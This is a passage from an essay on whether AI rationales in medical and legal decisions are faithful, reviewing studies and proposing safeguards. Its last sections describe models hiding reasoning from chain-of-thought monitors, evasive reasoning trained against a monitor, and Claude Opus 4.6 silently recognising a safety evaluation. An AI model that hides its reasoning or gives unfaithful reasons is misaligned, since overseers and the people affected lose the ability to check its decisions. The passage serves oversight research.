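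The EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, should make such claims easier for patients. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, and does not require claimants to prove negligence. Courts can order a developer to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely. It is uncertain how courts will treat an unfaithful rationale under either system.

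The usual remedy for a wrong legal decision is an appeal, because judges are generally immune from damages claims over their rulings. The same difficulty arises on appeal, because the higher court sees only the stated reasons.

### When the explainer has an interest in the result

These duties mostly leave the explanation to the organisation that made the decision or sold the software. That organisation wants the recipient to accept the result, and it can usually choose from many possible explanations. Three technical studies show how much freedom the organisation has in choosing. They tested or analysed software that explains a model's output, rather than rationales the model writes itself.

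*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack and colleagues, 2020) showed that developers can hide a model's bias from two popular explanation methods. Both methods make many altered copies of a person's data, run them through the model and see which changes affect the output. The altered copies often look unlike any real person's data, so the researchers built models that detected the copies and handled them differently. These models based their decisions about real people on race or another sensitive trait, but used a harmless feature for the altered copies. As a result, the explanations tended to name the harmless feature. The tests used data on reoffending, crime and credit.

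This trick requires deliberate deception. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji and colleagues, 2019) describes another deception, which leaves the biased model unchanged. The researchers searched for simple sets of rules that reproduced most of a model's decisions while looking fairer than the model. They found such rules for models that predicted income and reoffending. An organisation could present the rules as an explanation of its system.

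An invented example shows why this works. A benefits system refuses 120 of 200 claimants from one clinic (60%) and 240 of 800 from elsewhere (30%). The agency finds a simple medical rule that would refuse the same 240, but only 60 of the clinic's patients. The rule agrees with the system on 940 of 1,000 decisions (94%) and refuses 30% of each group. It looks accurate and fair because all 60 disagreements are clinic patients whom the system refused and the rule would have approved. They have the strongest grounds for complaint, and the rule doesn't explain their refusals.

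Bordt and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that an organisation may not have to search hard for a convenient explanation. Different explanation methods, or different settings of one method, can give different reasons for the same decision, and often there is no agreed way to tell which is right. An organisation whose interests conflict with the recipient's can therefore pick the reason that suits it best. An outside examiner with enough access to check that choice could usually test the model directly. Bordt and colleagues conclude that post-hoc explanation methods can't achieve the law's aims when the two sides have opposing interests.

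The kind of explanation the EU Court suggested to Dun & Bradstreet is less ambiguous, because changing one fact either alters the result or doesn't. But the company still chooses which fact to report. It could truthfully tell a customer that a higher income would have led to approval, without mentioning that a different postcode would have too. She might then spend a year trying to earn more. With a language model, the company could also generate several rationales and send the best one.

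In *Lost in Translation*, Wasserman-Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023) compare such explanations with four purposes of giving reasons in law: improving the decision, supporting due process, recognising human agency and strengthening the decision-maker's authority. They argue that explanations aimed at the people affected largely fail to serve the first three purposes but can serve the fourth. If so, a duty to explain could make people more willing to accept decisions without making those decisions easier to challenge.

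### What explanation rights can still achieve

Supporters of explanation rights see them as a first step towards challenging a decision. The *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025), published on the website of Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium), describes an explanation as something people often need before they can claim compensation or go to court. According to a contribution published by AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms in society, Article 86 is welcome but will probably have limited practical effect, because it covers only high-risk systems and the GDPR already contains an equivalent right.

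CK's case supports the more hopeful view. Without a right to an explanation, she would have had only a refusal. The right led the firm to make specific statements, which a court could compare with the actual decision and find inconsistent. It also gave the data protection authority and the courts a reason to demand more. But few people would pursue a dispute over a €10 phone contract for as long as she did. An Austrian court ruled in her favour in October 2019, and she was still trying to enforce that ruling when the EU Court gave its answer more than five years later.

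Consumer groups could do more with the same right than one person can. If a group collected 500 explanations from one lender, it could look for customers with the same stated facts but different results, which would suggest that an unstated factor had affected the decisions. It could then report the pattern to a data protection authority, which can obtain all the information it needs from the lender under the GDPR. Bordt and colleagues are right that an examiner with full access could test the model without any explanation, but customers rarely have that access. Disputing an explanation is one way they can get an authority or a court to use its own access.

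## Should AI meet a standard that human doctors and judges do not?

Doctors and judges should give their real reasons too, but people can fairly demand more proof from an AI system because they can test it in ways they can't test a person. The case against demanding more is still strong. Doctors and judges also give reasons that had little to do with their decisions, often without knowing it, and patients and defendants routinely accept those reasons. If a hospital rejects an AI system that diagnoses more accurately than its doctors, only because the system's rationales are unfaithful, some patients will die because of a standard that the doctors don't meet either.

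The same objection applies in law. Paar (2026) argues that AI can't do a judge's job, partly because it can't provide reasoned justifications. That argument needs evidence that the reasons human judges give are better.

### How people explain their own choices

The psychologists Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 shoppers which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality (*Telling More Than We Can Know*, 1977). The pairs were identical, but the shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason. When the researchers asked directly whether position had mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

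Another of their studies resembled the removal tests on language models. They gave 152 students a passage from a novel in which a drunk mother accidentally drowns her baby, and omitted from some copies a description of the baby's messy crib. Of the students who read the description, 86% said it had increased the story's emotional impact. But students who read the story without it reported almost exactly the same impact.

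Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices by working out what would plausibly have caused them, rather than by observing what did, so their explanations are right only when the real cause is also an obvious one. If they are right, human explanations will tend to be plausible whether or not they are faithful.

These studies don't show that people are usually wrong about their reasons. Nisbett and Wilson looked for situations in which they expected mistakes, and a shopper choosing between identical stockings has no good reason for the choice. *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend* contrasts Nisbett and Wilson's pessimism with the view of Ericsson and Simon, who in 1984 defended verbal reports as valuable evidence about thinking. Ericsson and Simon trusted what people say while working on a problem more than the explanations they give afterwards.

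Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to detect when an individual gives reasons that could not be the real ones. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which woman was more attractive. After some of the choices, the experimenter handed participants the photograph they had chosen and asked them to explain why. For three of the pairs, he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead. Participants noticed the swap immediately in 46 of 354 trials (13%). Including swaps that participants later said they had noticed, the figure was at most 26%.

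The other participants explained a choice they hadn't made. Raters who didn't know which photographs the experimenter had switched found these explanations as confident and detailed as the rest. Some participants cited a feature that only the woman they had rejected had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde. Others cited a feature that only their original choice had, such as a smile when the woman in front of them looked solemn, so participants sometimes gave their real reason despite the switch.

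Hall and colleagues (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, repeated the trick with jam and tea. People noticed no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the jam changed from cinnamon-apple to bitter grapefruit. But these were quick choices with nothing at stake. Doctors and judges have training, written records and more time, so the reasons they give might be more reliable.

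### What sways judges

*Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016) tested US federal judges on a realistic appeal. The defendant was a general who had supplied a foreign army that he knew was committing war crimes. The only legal question was whether aiding a war crime requires help "specifically directed" at the crime. Both sides agreed that he had to go free if this was required.

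Each of the 32 judges decided the case of one of two defendants, assigned at random. One was a Croat who regretted the bloodshed and later worked for reconciliation. The other was a Serb nationalist who said his only regret was that too few of Serbia's enemies had died. This difference had no bearing on guilt. Each judge also received one of two precedents. One helped the defence by mentioning the "specifically directed" requirement in passing, and the other rejected the requirement after a long analysis. The table shows how many judges upheld the conviction, counted from the decisions printed in Spamann and Klöhn's *Online Appendix*.

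| Defendant | Precedent helped the defence | Precedent helped the prosecution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic | 3 of 6 | 4 of 11 | 7 of 17 (41%) |
| Unsympathetic | 6 of 8 | 7 of 7 | 13 of 15 (87%) |
| Total | 9 of 14 (64%) | 11 of 18 (61%) | 20 of 32 (63%) |

The defendant's character changed the rate at which judges upheld the conviction by 45 percentage points, while the precedent had almost no effect. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more, and the judges' written reasons suggested the same. Twenty judges discussed the precedent, but only one mentioned the sympathetic defendant's remorse, and that judge dismissed it and upheld the conviction.

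The judges' use of the precedents looks partly like post hoc rationalisation. Six judges discussed the precedent that helped the unsympathetic defendant, and five of them declined to follow it. All five who discussed the precedent that hurt him followed it, but when the same precedent hurt the sympathetic defendant, only three of the six who discussed it did so. The numbers are very small. The precedent that hurt the defendants was also the stronger of the two, which gave judges a legal reason to prefer it, but its strength can't explain why they followed it less often when the defendant was sympathetic.

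Three judges also seem to have entered the wrong decision, since their reasons support the opposite result. Correcting these entries reduces the difference between the defendants to about 40 percentage points (93% versus 53%).

Larger studies cast more doubt on the effect of sympathy. *Are There Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging Around the World?* (Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues, 2020) reports results for 299 judges in seven countries, including 29 of the Americans. Judges upheld the unsympathetic defendant's conviction 9 percentage points more often, which could be chance (p = 0.06). The Americans account for about 4 of those points, so the difference in the other six countries was probably only 5 or 6 points. *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (Klerman and Spamann, 2022) reports a new experiment in which 61 federal judges decided a car accident case and sympathy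 had no detectable effect.

The finding that the law only weakly influences judges has held up better. In the seven-country study, some judges received a precedent that had acquitted a defendant on exactly the same facts. They upheld the conviction only 6 percentage points less often than judges who received the precedent that favored the prosecution. The difference was 11 points among judges who discussed the precedent in their reasons, but that could also be due to chance. Klerman and Spamann found at best weak evidence that the law affected decisions.

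An irrelevant number affected the judges' sentences in the seven-country study. The instructions explained the task with an example of 10, 25 or 40 years, and judges who saw a higher number tended to choose a longer sentence.

These experiments used unsettled legal questions. Spamann and colleagues point out that US courts have consistently followed the Supreme Court's 2015 ruling on same-sex marriage, including courts that had previously ruled the other way. Judges' reasons are therefore probably more faithful when the law is clear than in difficult cases, where the losing side most needs them.

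### The same appeal before a language model

In *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran gave the war crimes appeal to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The precedent strongly affected its decisions, but the defendant's character did not. In this respect, the model resembled the 91 law students Spamann and Klöhn tested on the same case in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (2024). Posner and Saran tried to make the model behave more like the judges, for example by telling it to consider sympathy or to predict how a panel would rule, but it continued to dismiss sympathy as legally irrelevant, according to their summary, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025).

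If GPT-4o's reasons cited the precedent and ignored the defendant's character, they were more faithful on these two points than the judges' reasons. The result may not extend far. The appeal closely follows a real case that GPT-4o may have met in training, and in the tests by Sadhu and colleagues, smaller models often kept their verdict when the law changed. Nor did the experiment look for influences other than precedent and sympathy. Posner himself said in an April 2026 lecture that it isn't clear whether a model's stated reasons are what motivated its decisions, as reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

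Posner and Saran don't regard the model's behaviour as an advantage. In a passage that Norton and Rapoport (2025) quote in *Cyber-U*, they argue that human judges can depart from a rule when following it would lead to a bad outcome. They also reason that GPT-4o must be a worse judge than the professionals because it decided like a student. That would follow only if experience had made the judges more sensitive to sympathy and this had improved their decisions. The later studies leave it unclear whether sympathy has an effect at all.

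Their defence also doesn't justify leaving out the real reason. If a judge thinks a remorseful general deserves mercy, she can write that, and the prosecutor can reply that remorse after a war doesn't change what the general did during it. None of the judges who acquitted him wrote anything like that.

### What doctors report

There is less evidence about doctors. Evans and colleagues (1995), in *General practitioners' tacit and stated policies in the prescription of lipid lowering agents*, asked British family doctors whether they would prescribe cholesterol-lowering drugs to many imaginary patients, and estimated statistically which facts had affected each doctor's decisions. The doctors tended to name more factors than had a measurable effect. As with the models, though, some factors that looked unused may only have been redundant.

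Doctors' decisions can also depend on a patient's race and sex. In a study by Schulman and colleagues (1999), 720 US doctors each watched a recorded interview with an actor playing a patient with chest pain. The actors all used the same script. The doctors recommended cardiac catheterisation, a test for blocked heart arteries, for 90.6% of the white men, white women and Black men, but only 78.8% of the Black women. Because each doctor saw only one patient, none could have noticed the difference. The study did not compare the doctors' reasons, but few doctors would have given race or sex as a reason for not recommending the test.

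### Is a stricter demand a double standard?

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that people ask too much of AI because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. A judge explains her decisions in terms of beliefs, aims and evidence, and nobody asks her to describe the activity of her neurons. Zerilli and colleagues think explanations of AI decisions should be at the same level.

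This is a good argument against demanding an account of everything a model computes, but a weaker one against demanding faithful rationales, which don't need that much detail. "I recommended jail because of the postcode" is the same kind of statement as "I recommended jail because he missed a hearing", so asking which is true doesn't hold AI to a higher standard of explanation.

*Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (London, 2019) argues that medicine already accepts treatments whose workings nobody understands. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and how lithium treats bipolar disorder is still uncertain. Because medical theories are often incomplete or wrong, London thinks verifying that a tool gives accurate results can matter more than explaining how it produces them.

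But a doctor who prescribes lithium knows that how it works is uncertain, while a doctor who reads an unfaithful rationale thinks they know why the system made its diagnosis. London's argument therefore supports an accurate system that gives no reasons more strongly than it supports one that gives unfaithful reasons. In the trials described earlier, written explanations could make people more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis, a harm that a system without explanations would avoid.

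A tested drug is also more predictable than a tested model. Lithium is the same substance in every hospital, but the drain detector's accuracy depends on how many patients already have a drain.

### Cross-examination and liability

One reply to the double-standard objection is that people can cross-examine a human decision-maker. Cross-examination works well when someone is hiding the real reason, as when the Commerce Department's policy director testified in the census case, but it works badly when the person doesn't know the reason. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers denied that an item's position had affected their choice when asked directly, and more questioning would not have revealed the effect. Litigants also can't normally question a judge about how she reached her decision.

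Liability is a better reason to hold AI to a higher standard, at least in comparison with doctors. A doctor who may lose a lawsuit or a licence has a reason to check a doubtful diagnosis. Those penalties don't apply to a model, although its developer and the hospital do have something to lose. But liability encourages careful decisions more than faithful explanations, and judges are mostly immune from it. This argument supports holding someone responsible for an AI system's mistakes, which a hospital could do without knowing whether the system's explanations are faithful.

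### Different errors and repeated ones

Another reply is that one model can make the same mistake thousands of times, whereas people's mistakes vary. Suppose officials, each for their own reasons, wrongly refuse 1,000 of 10,000 valid benefit claims. A different official then reviews each refusal. If the reviewers also wrongly refuse 10% of valid claims, and their errors are unrelated to the first officials' errors, the review corrects 900 refusals and leaves 100.

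Suppose a single model decides all the claims and refuses everyone from one clinic, which treats 10% of the claimants. This also produces 1,000 wrong refusals, but running the model again will repeat nearly all of them. Asking another agency won't help if it uses the same model. An unfaithful rationale makes this worse, because 1,000 people receive sensible medical reasons and none of them learns that they all came from the same clinic.

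Human errors are less independent than this example assumes. Schulman's doctors were less likely to recommend the test for the same group of patients, so a second opinion would often have repeated the first doctor's mistake. Varied decisions are also unfair, because a defendant could get two extra years depending on which judge was available. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two invented criminal cases, and the models' sentences varied much less than the judges'.

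Repeated errors can also be easier to find. If the agency compared refusal rates by clinic, 1,000 wrong refusals from one clinic would stand out, while 1,000 mistakes scattered among many officials might show no pattern. The agency could then correct the model once, instead of retraining every official. But somebody has to make the comparison, and the repeated error causes harm even if nobody does.

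### Changing one fact

The biggest difference between people and models is that a counterfactual test works on a model but not on a judge, who would remember the first version of the case. Researchers can only compare groups of judges, so they can't tell what influenced any one of them. In Spamann and Klöhn's experiment, ten of the judges who saw the sympathetic general acquitted him. Only about two would have done so at the acquittal rate of the judges who saw the other general. The general's character therefore probably explains about eight of the acquittals, but nobody can tell which ones.

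A model is potentially more accountable than a judge because a tester could rerun each defendant's case to check whether the model's explanation is faithful. It can be reasonable to require this test of a model even though a judge could not undergo it, which answers much of the double-standard objection. But if nobody is allowed to rerun the model, it is as hard to check as a judge and may be repeating its errors in many more cases.

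### Where medicine and law differ

London's argument holds up best in medicine. A hospital that can compare an AI system's diagnoses with biopsies or later scans, for patients like its own, can learn how often the system is right without trusting its rationales. It can also look for repeated errors by checking the results separately for men and women, or for patients with and without drains. A system that does better than the hospital's doctors on these checks may be worth using even if its rationales are unfaithful, as long as nobody mistakes them for an account of how it reached the diagnosis.

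Doctors can't always check whether a diagnosis was correct. A patient who recovers after taking antibiotics for pneumonia may never have had it. Many psychiatric diagnoses have no laboratory test, so doctors judge them largely by the reasons given. When accuracy is this hard to establish, a false reason does more damage.

In law, accuracy is usually hard to measure. In the invented disability case, no later event will show whether the woman should have received the benefit. Bail is a partial exception because a court learns whether the people it released came back, but it never learns what the people it jailed would have done. London's argument depends on a good measure of accuracy, so it is weak in most legal cases.

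The double-standard objection is also weaker in law, where some rules already require people to give their real reasons. In *Batson* and the census case, a neutral or sensible explanation wasn't enough if the evidence proved it was a pretext. Courts tolerate many unfaithful human reasons because they can't detect them. Rerunning a model would therefore help enforce an existing standard, at least where a decision's legality depends on what caused it as well as on whether someone can justify it.

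This reasoning also applies to human judges, as far as they can be tested. A court system could compare how its judges treat similar defendants. A large unexplained gap would be a reason to investigate, though it couldn't prove what had influenced a particular judge. If a judge signs a ruling that a model drafted, a tester could rerun the model but couldn't measure how much the draft had influenced the judge.

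## Which safeguards reduce the risk?

No safeguard yet makes a language model's rationales reliably faithful, so the most useful safeguards work even when a rationale is unfaithful. A hospital or agency can test what changes a system's answers, use a simple model whose rule people can read, or ask for evidence that settles the question without the rationale. There is weaker evidence that training models to reason better or having a second model check their reasons reduces the risk.

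### Testing with changed facts

Before an agency buys an AI system, it can run its own past files through the system several times, changing one fact each time, such as the claimant's sex, race, postcode or clinic. A hospital can do the same with patients' details, and can also swap or withhold their scans. The studies described earlier found serious faults this way, including models that gave the same answer whatever the X-ray showed. The studies did not measure whether finding such faults led to fewer wrong decisions.

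Testing has to continue after the purchase because the developer may update the model. Suppose the agency in the disability case reruns 500 files a month, once unchanged and once with a different clinic's name. If the result changes in 3% of the unchanged reruns and 9% of the reruns with a different name, the name probably affects about 6% of decisions, or 30 of the 500. The 1,000 extra runs may cost less than paying staff to decide which changes are legitimate.

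Missing images have a cheaper remedy. Ordinary software can refuse to pass on a question about a scan unless the request contains a readable scan. This doesn't help if the model receives the scan and ignores it, so the hospital should also test the model with blank, scrambled and missing images. Zafar and colleagues did this with several versions of a small model. The version rewarded only for correct answers, described earlier, scored 58.8% with the right images and 54.8% with none. The original model scored 56.5% and 34.5%, so the extra training had raised accuracy mainly when there was nothing to see. (The paper's text describes the trained version as doing best without images, but its own results contradict this.)

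Testers can only change factors they have thought of. *Biases in the Blind Spot* describes an automated system that proposes traits to test, which reduces this problem but can't remove it. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Loss of Oversight*, a report for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) based on interviews with 25 experts, Taylor (2026) warns that this already threatens the validity of some audits. Real files with one small change should be harder to recognise as tests than invented cases.

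### Comparing hospitals and groups of patients

Testing a system at a new hospital can expose a shortcut that works only at the old ones, as it did with the pneumonia model trained at Mount Sinai and the NIH. But it can't expose a shortcut that works everywhere, and a model that detects chest drains instead of collapsed lungs might score well at many hospitals because drains are a common treatment. Finding that fault requires comparing the model's results for patients who have drains with its results for those who don't.

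Small groups make the comparison difficult. If a hospital has 20 X-rays of collapsed lungs without drains and the system detects 12 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate runs from about 39% to 78%. Pooling X-rays from several hospitals would narrow the interval, but a person or program would have to label the drains in every image. Equal accuracy in both groups would show that the system works for both, but its rationales could still be false.

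### Simple models whose rule is the explanation

The classic argument for avoiding the problem altogether is Rudin's (2019) *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. If a separate explanation matched a complex model in every case, it could replace the model. An explanation that matches it in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the reader doesn't know which ones. Rudin therefore recommends models simple enough for people to read their rules directly.

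One of Rudin's examples is a rule that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Florida, the rule was about as accurate as COMPAS. A defendant can check whether the rule fits his record and can also object to it, for instance because it treats young men more harshly than young women.

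Simple models are often nearly as accurate as complex ones when the input is a table of facts such as age, blood pressure and test results. Christodoulou and colleagues (2019) reviewed 71 studies of medical prediction. In the comparisons least prone to bias, they found that machine learning performed no better than logistic regression, a standard method that adds up weighted factors.

Interpretable models are harder to build for images. Donnelly and colleagues (2024) built AsymMirai, which predicts breast cancer risk from differences between the left and right breasts on a mammogram. Its AUC for cancer within one year was 0.79, compared with 0.84 for Mirai, the more complex model it is based on. A radiologist can see which difference raised the score, but AsymMirai still uses Mirai's first layers to process the image, so part of the calculation remains hidden.

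A readable rule can also contain a spurious correlation, as Caruana's pneumonia model did when it treated asthma as protective, but a doctor can notice it. Long written records are a further problem because a simple rule can't use them until the text has been turned into facts. If a language model does this, the clinic's name in the disability case might lead it to record falsely that the woman can sit for six hours, and the simple rule would then work exactly as stated on a false input.

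### Rationales that a reader can check

Fok and Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that explanations help people make better decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. For example, if an AI system draws a route out of a maze, anyone can check the route by tracing it, regardless of how the system found it.

People can check some AI answers to medical and legal questions directly against the evidence. If a system rejects a claim for arriving a month late and links to the date stamp, an official can check the date and the deadline. Developers can make such checks possible by linking each statement in a rationale to a line in the patient's record, an outlined area of the scan or a paragraph of a judgment. A reader who follows the links will catch invented findings and court cases without trusting the system's account of its reasoning.

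The links show that the evidence exists, but not that the system used it. They also leave out whatever the system didn't cite. In the disability case, a refusal could link correctly to a report that the woman can sit for six hours and never mention the specialist's contrary report. Asking the system for the best evidence on both sides would help, but to be sure nothing is missing, an official has to read the whole file, which uses up much of the time the system saved.

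Checkable rationales work best when the cited evidence is enough to settle the question. A date stamp can be enough, but a haze on an X-ray is not, because several diseases can cause it.

### Training models to use the evidence

Developers can also try to train the shortcut out of a model. Zafar and colleagues trained a small model, CORAL, by giving it one point for a correct answer and half a point if its answer changed when they swapped the image for a similar one with a different label. They then tested it on 400 medical questions.

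| | Original model | CORAL |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the right image | 56.5% | 63.3% |
| Accuracy with a scrambled image | 43.8% | 46.8% |
| Accuracy with no image | 34.5% | 50.8% |
| Answers that changed when the image was scrambled | 48.2% | 30.2% |
| Wrong with the right image but correct with a scrambled one | 14.0% | 6.0% |

The gain in accuracy with the right image was statistically significant, though the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.75 to 12.5 points. Zafar and colleagues also stress the fall in the last row, which they treat as a drop in visual hallucination. But a model that changes fewer answers has fewer chances to correct a wrong one, so some of that fall follows from the drop in changed answers in the row above. On the same figures, cases in which the model answered correctly with the real image and wrongly with the scrambled one also fell, from about 27% to 22.5%.

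The fourth row shows the opposite of what the training was meant to achieve. Zafar and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the method as useful but incomplete. Some of the swapped images were nearly identical to the originals, so the reward may sometimes have encouraged a change that nothing in the image justified. Three of the four test sets had also supplied training images. On the fourth, accuracy rose by 6 points, which could be due to chance. Most importantly for this report, CORAL gives answers without reasons, so its results are not evidence that the training makes rationales more faithful.

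In *When Models Learn to Ask Why*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained the reasoning of their model, MedCausalX, on examples in which a flawed chain of thought was followed by a corrected one. They created the flaws by moving the box that marks a body part or by substituting the wrong disease. Later training rewarded correct answers, the right format and reasoning steps that followed from one another.

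Across four sets of medical questions, MedCausalX averaged 81.2% accuracy, compared with 79.1% for the best rival. Of the findings and other items it mentioned, 36.4% were not in the image or the reference answer, versus 47.1% for the same rival. It was also better at marking where a finding was, which gives a radiologist something to check. But when an image contained several regions to find, it scored only 29.8 out of 100 for locating them.

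These results show better answers and fewer inventions, but they don't show that the reasons became more faithful. GPT-4o scored whether the steps followed from one another by reading the text, which could not reveal whether those steps had produced the diagnosis. A model could receive the reward for coherently describing a pleural line even if it had based its diagnosis on a chest drain. The researchers also made up the errors in the training examples, and these may not resemble the shortcuts a model learns from hospital data. A better test would remove the drain from the image and compare how often this changed the diagnosis before and after training.

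### Using a second model as a checker

A second model can read every rationale, which no hospital or court has the staff to do, but a convincing rationale may persuade that model too. In *Med-StepBench*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) asked models whether statements about cancer scans matched the images. Some statements were false, and in some runs the researchers added a plausible but incorrect rationale. The table shows the share of false statements that each model caught.

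| Checker | No rationale | Rationale by a language model | Rationale by a clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 96% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 98% | 74% |
| MedM-VL 3D | 90% | 86% | 72% |
| Med-Flamingo | 84% | 24% | 76% |
| MedM-VL 2D | 60% | 57% | 58% |

Rationales written by clinicians misled both Gemini models, while those written by a language model slightly helped them. Both kinds misled Med-Flamingo, an older medical model, but the language model's misled it far more. Neither kind had much effect on MedM-VL 2D. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the clinicians' rationales were usually more persuasive because they resembled the reports that the models had learned from.

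However, these checkers were poor even without a rationale. When Gemini 2.5 Flash labeled a statement false, it was right only 50% of the time. If half of the statements were false, it must have rejected about 96% of the true ones without a rationale and about 83% with a clinician's rationale. The rationale made it less likely to reject statements in general, but it could barely distinguish true statements from false ones with or without it. Newer models may do much better, but before using one, a hospital should measure how often it rejects true statements and how often it accepts false ones.

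*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) asks whether a checker can recognise a bad argument when its conclusion looks acceptable. A checker that looks only at conclusions will approve any shortcut that leads to the right diagnosis. But even a checker that judges arguments well can't expose an unfaithful rationale that is true and coherent, and neither can a human reader. The paper also cites evidence that training a model against a monitor can produce reasoning that evades the monitor, so rewards like the one GPT-4o gave MedCausalX call for caution.

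It is safer to give a second model the original record without the first model's answer or reasons, and ask for its own answer. The second model then can't be swayed by the first one's reasons, and staff can review the cases where the two disagree. Agreement is weaker evidence, since two models trained on similar X-rays may both have learned to detect chest drains rather than disease.

### Who decides and who writes the reasons

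If clinicians or judges record their own decision before they see the system's, a reviewer can later check how often the system changed their minds. The trials described earlier that tested this order are too small to show that it prevents mistakes, but the record is still useful. A hospital could compare the cases in which its radiologists switched to the AI's diagnosis with later scans. Recording a decision first takes time, and users lose the benefit of seeing good advice early.

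Disclosure lets the losing side know that there is a system to question. A test is possible only if the organisation also logs the full input, the instructions, the output, and the model's version and settings. Logs of the model's reasoning may be incomplete. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that OpenAI's o-series and GPT-5.5 models give users only summaries of their chains of thought. The organisation also needs a contract that keeps the old version available, because a log is of little use for rerunning a case once the developer withdraws the model.

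Having a person write the reasons helps only if that person made the decision. An official who accepts the system's refusal and then looks through the file for a medical ground is doing what the Commerce Department's policy director did. Officials can avoid this by writing their reasons before they see the recommendation, but then the system saves them less work. An agency could require this only in the cases where it matters most, such as refusals of benefits that people live on.

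Court policies so far focus on responsibility and accuracy. In July 2025, the body that administers the US federal courts issued interim guidance that allows judges and their staff to use AI but warns against delegating core judicial functions to it, such as deciding cases. The guidance also tells them to verify what AI produces and consider whether to disclose its use, and it encourages individual courts to write their own policies.

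The same month, California adopted a rule requiring any state court that allows generative AI to have a policy on it. The policy must require staff to check the output and to disclose when a public document consists entirely of AI-generated material. A separate advisory standard, which covers the work of deciding cases, suggests that judges consider disclosing their use of AI. In England and Wales, judges are personally responsible for anything issued in their name, under guidance updated in October 2025. The guidance advises them against using AI for legal analysis or for research they can't verify, but doesn't generally require them to disclose how they prepared a judgment.

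These policies respond to a real problem. The federal judge William Matthewman (2026) wrote that it would be a very bad day for a judge to wake up and learn that one of their own orders contained AI hallucinations. Verifying the output catches invented precedents, but it doesn't show whether a real precedent played any part in the decision. If disclosure is optional, the judge also decides whether the parties find out that AI was used and can ask about it.

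### Less of the reasoning is visible

Many of these checks assume that the chain of thought contains at least some of the reasoning, but that assumption is getting weaker. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor models are declining. The accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), reports that some are declining faster than the institute had expected.

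One of the institute's tests had models answer maths problems without writing any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong maths competition student about 40 minutes, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The best earlier model had solved problems that would take about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute gave no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use.

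Many decisions in medicine and law, though different from these maths problems, may need less hidden reasoning. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* suggests that the equivalent of three minutes of human thought might be enough to choose among several visible options. If a model can choose a diagnosis without writing anything down, the reasons it writes need not be the ones that led to its choice.

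OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that models' thoughts would keep getting harder to monitor, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026). An OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), found that models reason better without a chain of thought as they get better at predicting text, which is the basic aim of their training. But *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind described the reasoning of its Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than that of earlier models but still legible and informative.

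### Reading the model's internal states

If models write down less of their reasoning, testers may have to look for it inside the models. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives this as one reason why Anthropic's interpretability team has changed its priorities. The team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of how models work, but now concentrates on research that could help with safety within about 18 months, including monitors that inspect a model's internal activity. Anthropic already uses some of these monitors, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

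One of the newer tools translates a model's internal activity into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe another model's hidden state in words, and a third to rebuild the hidden state from the description. A description scores higher when the rebuilt hidden state is closer to the original.

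The tool has revealed things that chains of thought left out. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 refused on ethical grounds to blackmail an engineer, but didn't mention that the situation might be a test. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that the translated states included the phrase "safety evaluation context". The tool also picked up user traits that a model could infer from context, such as gender and occupation, so it might show that a model had inferred a defendant's race from his dialect.

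A description that mentions race would not show that race affected the bail recommendation, because a model can represent a fact without using it. The descriptions are also machine-written explanations, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the training doesn't directly reward them for being faithful, so they checked their main findings by other methods. If a description mentions race, a tester could likewise check whether it matters by rerunning the case with a different dialect.

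Hospitals and courts can't see inside closed models, so for now these tools are more useful to developers and any outside examiners they give access to. But a hospital can run a changed-facts test on a closed model through its ordinary interface.

### Which safeguard addresses which failure

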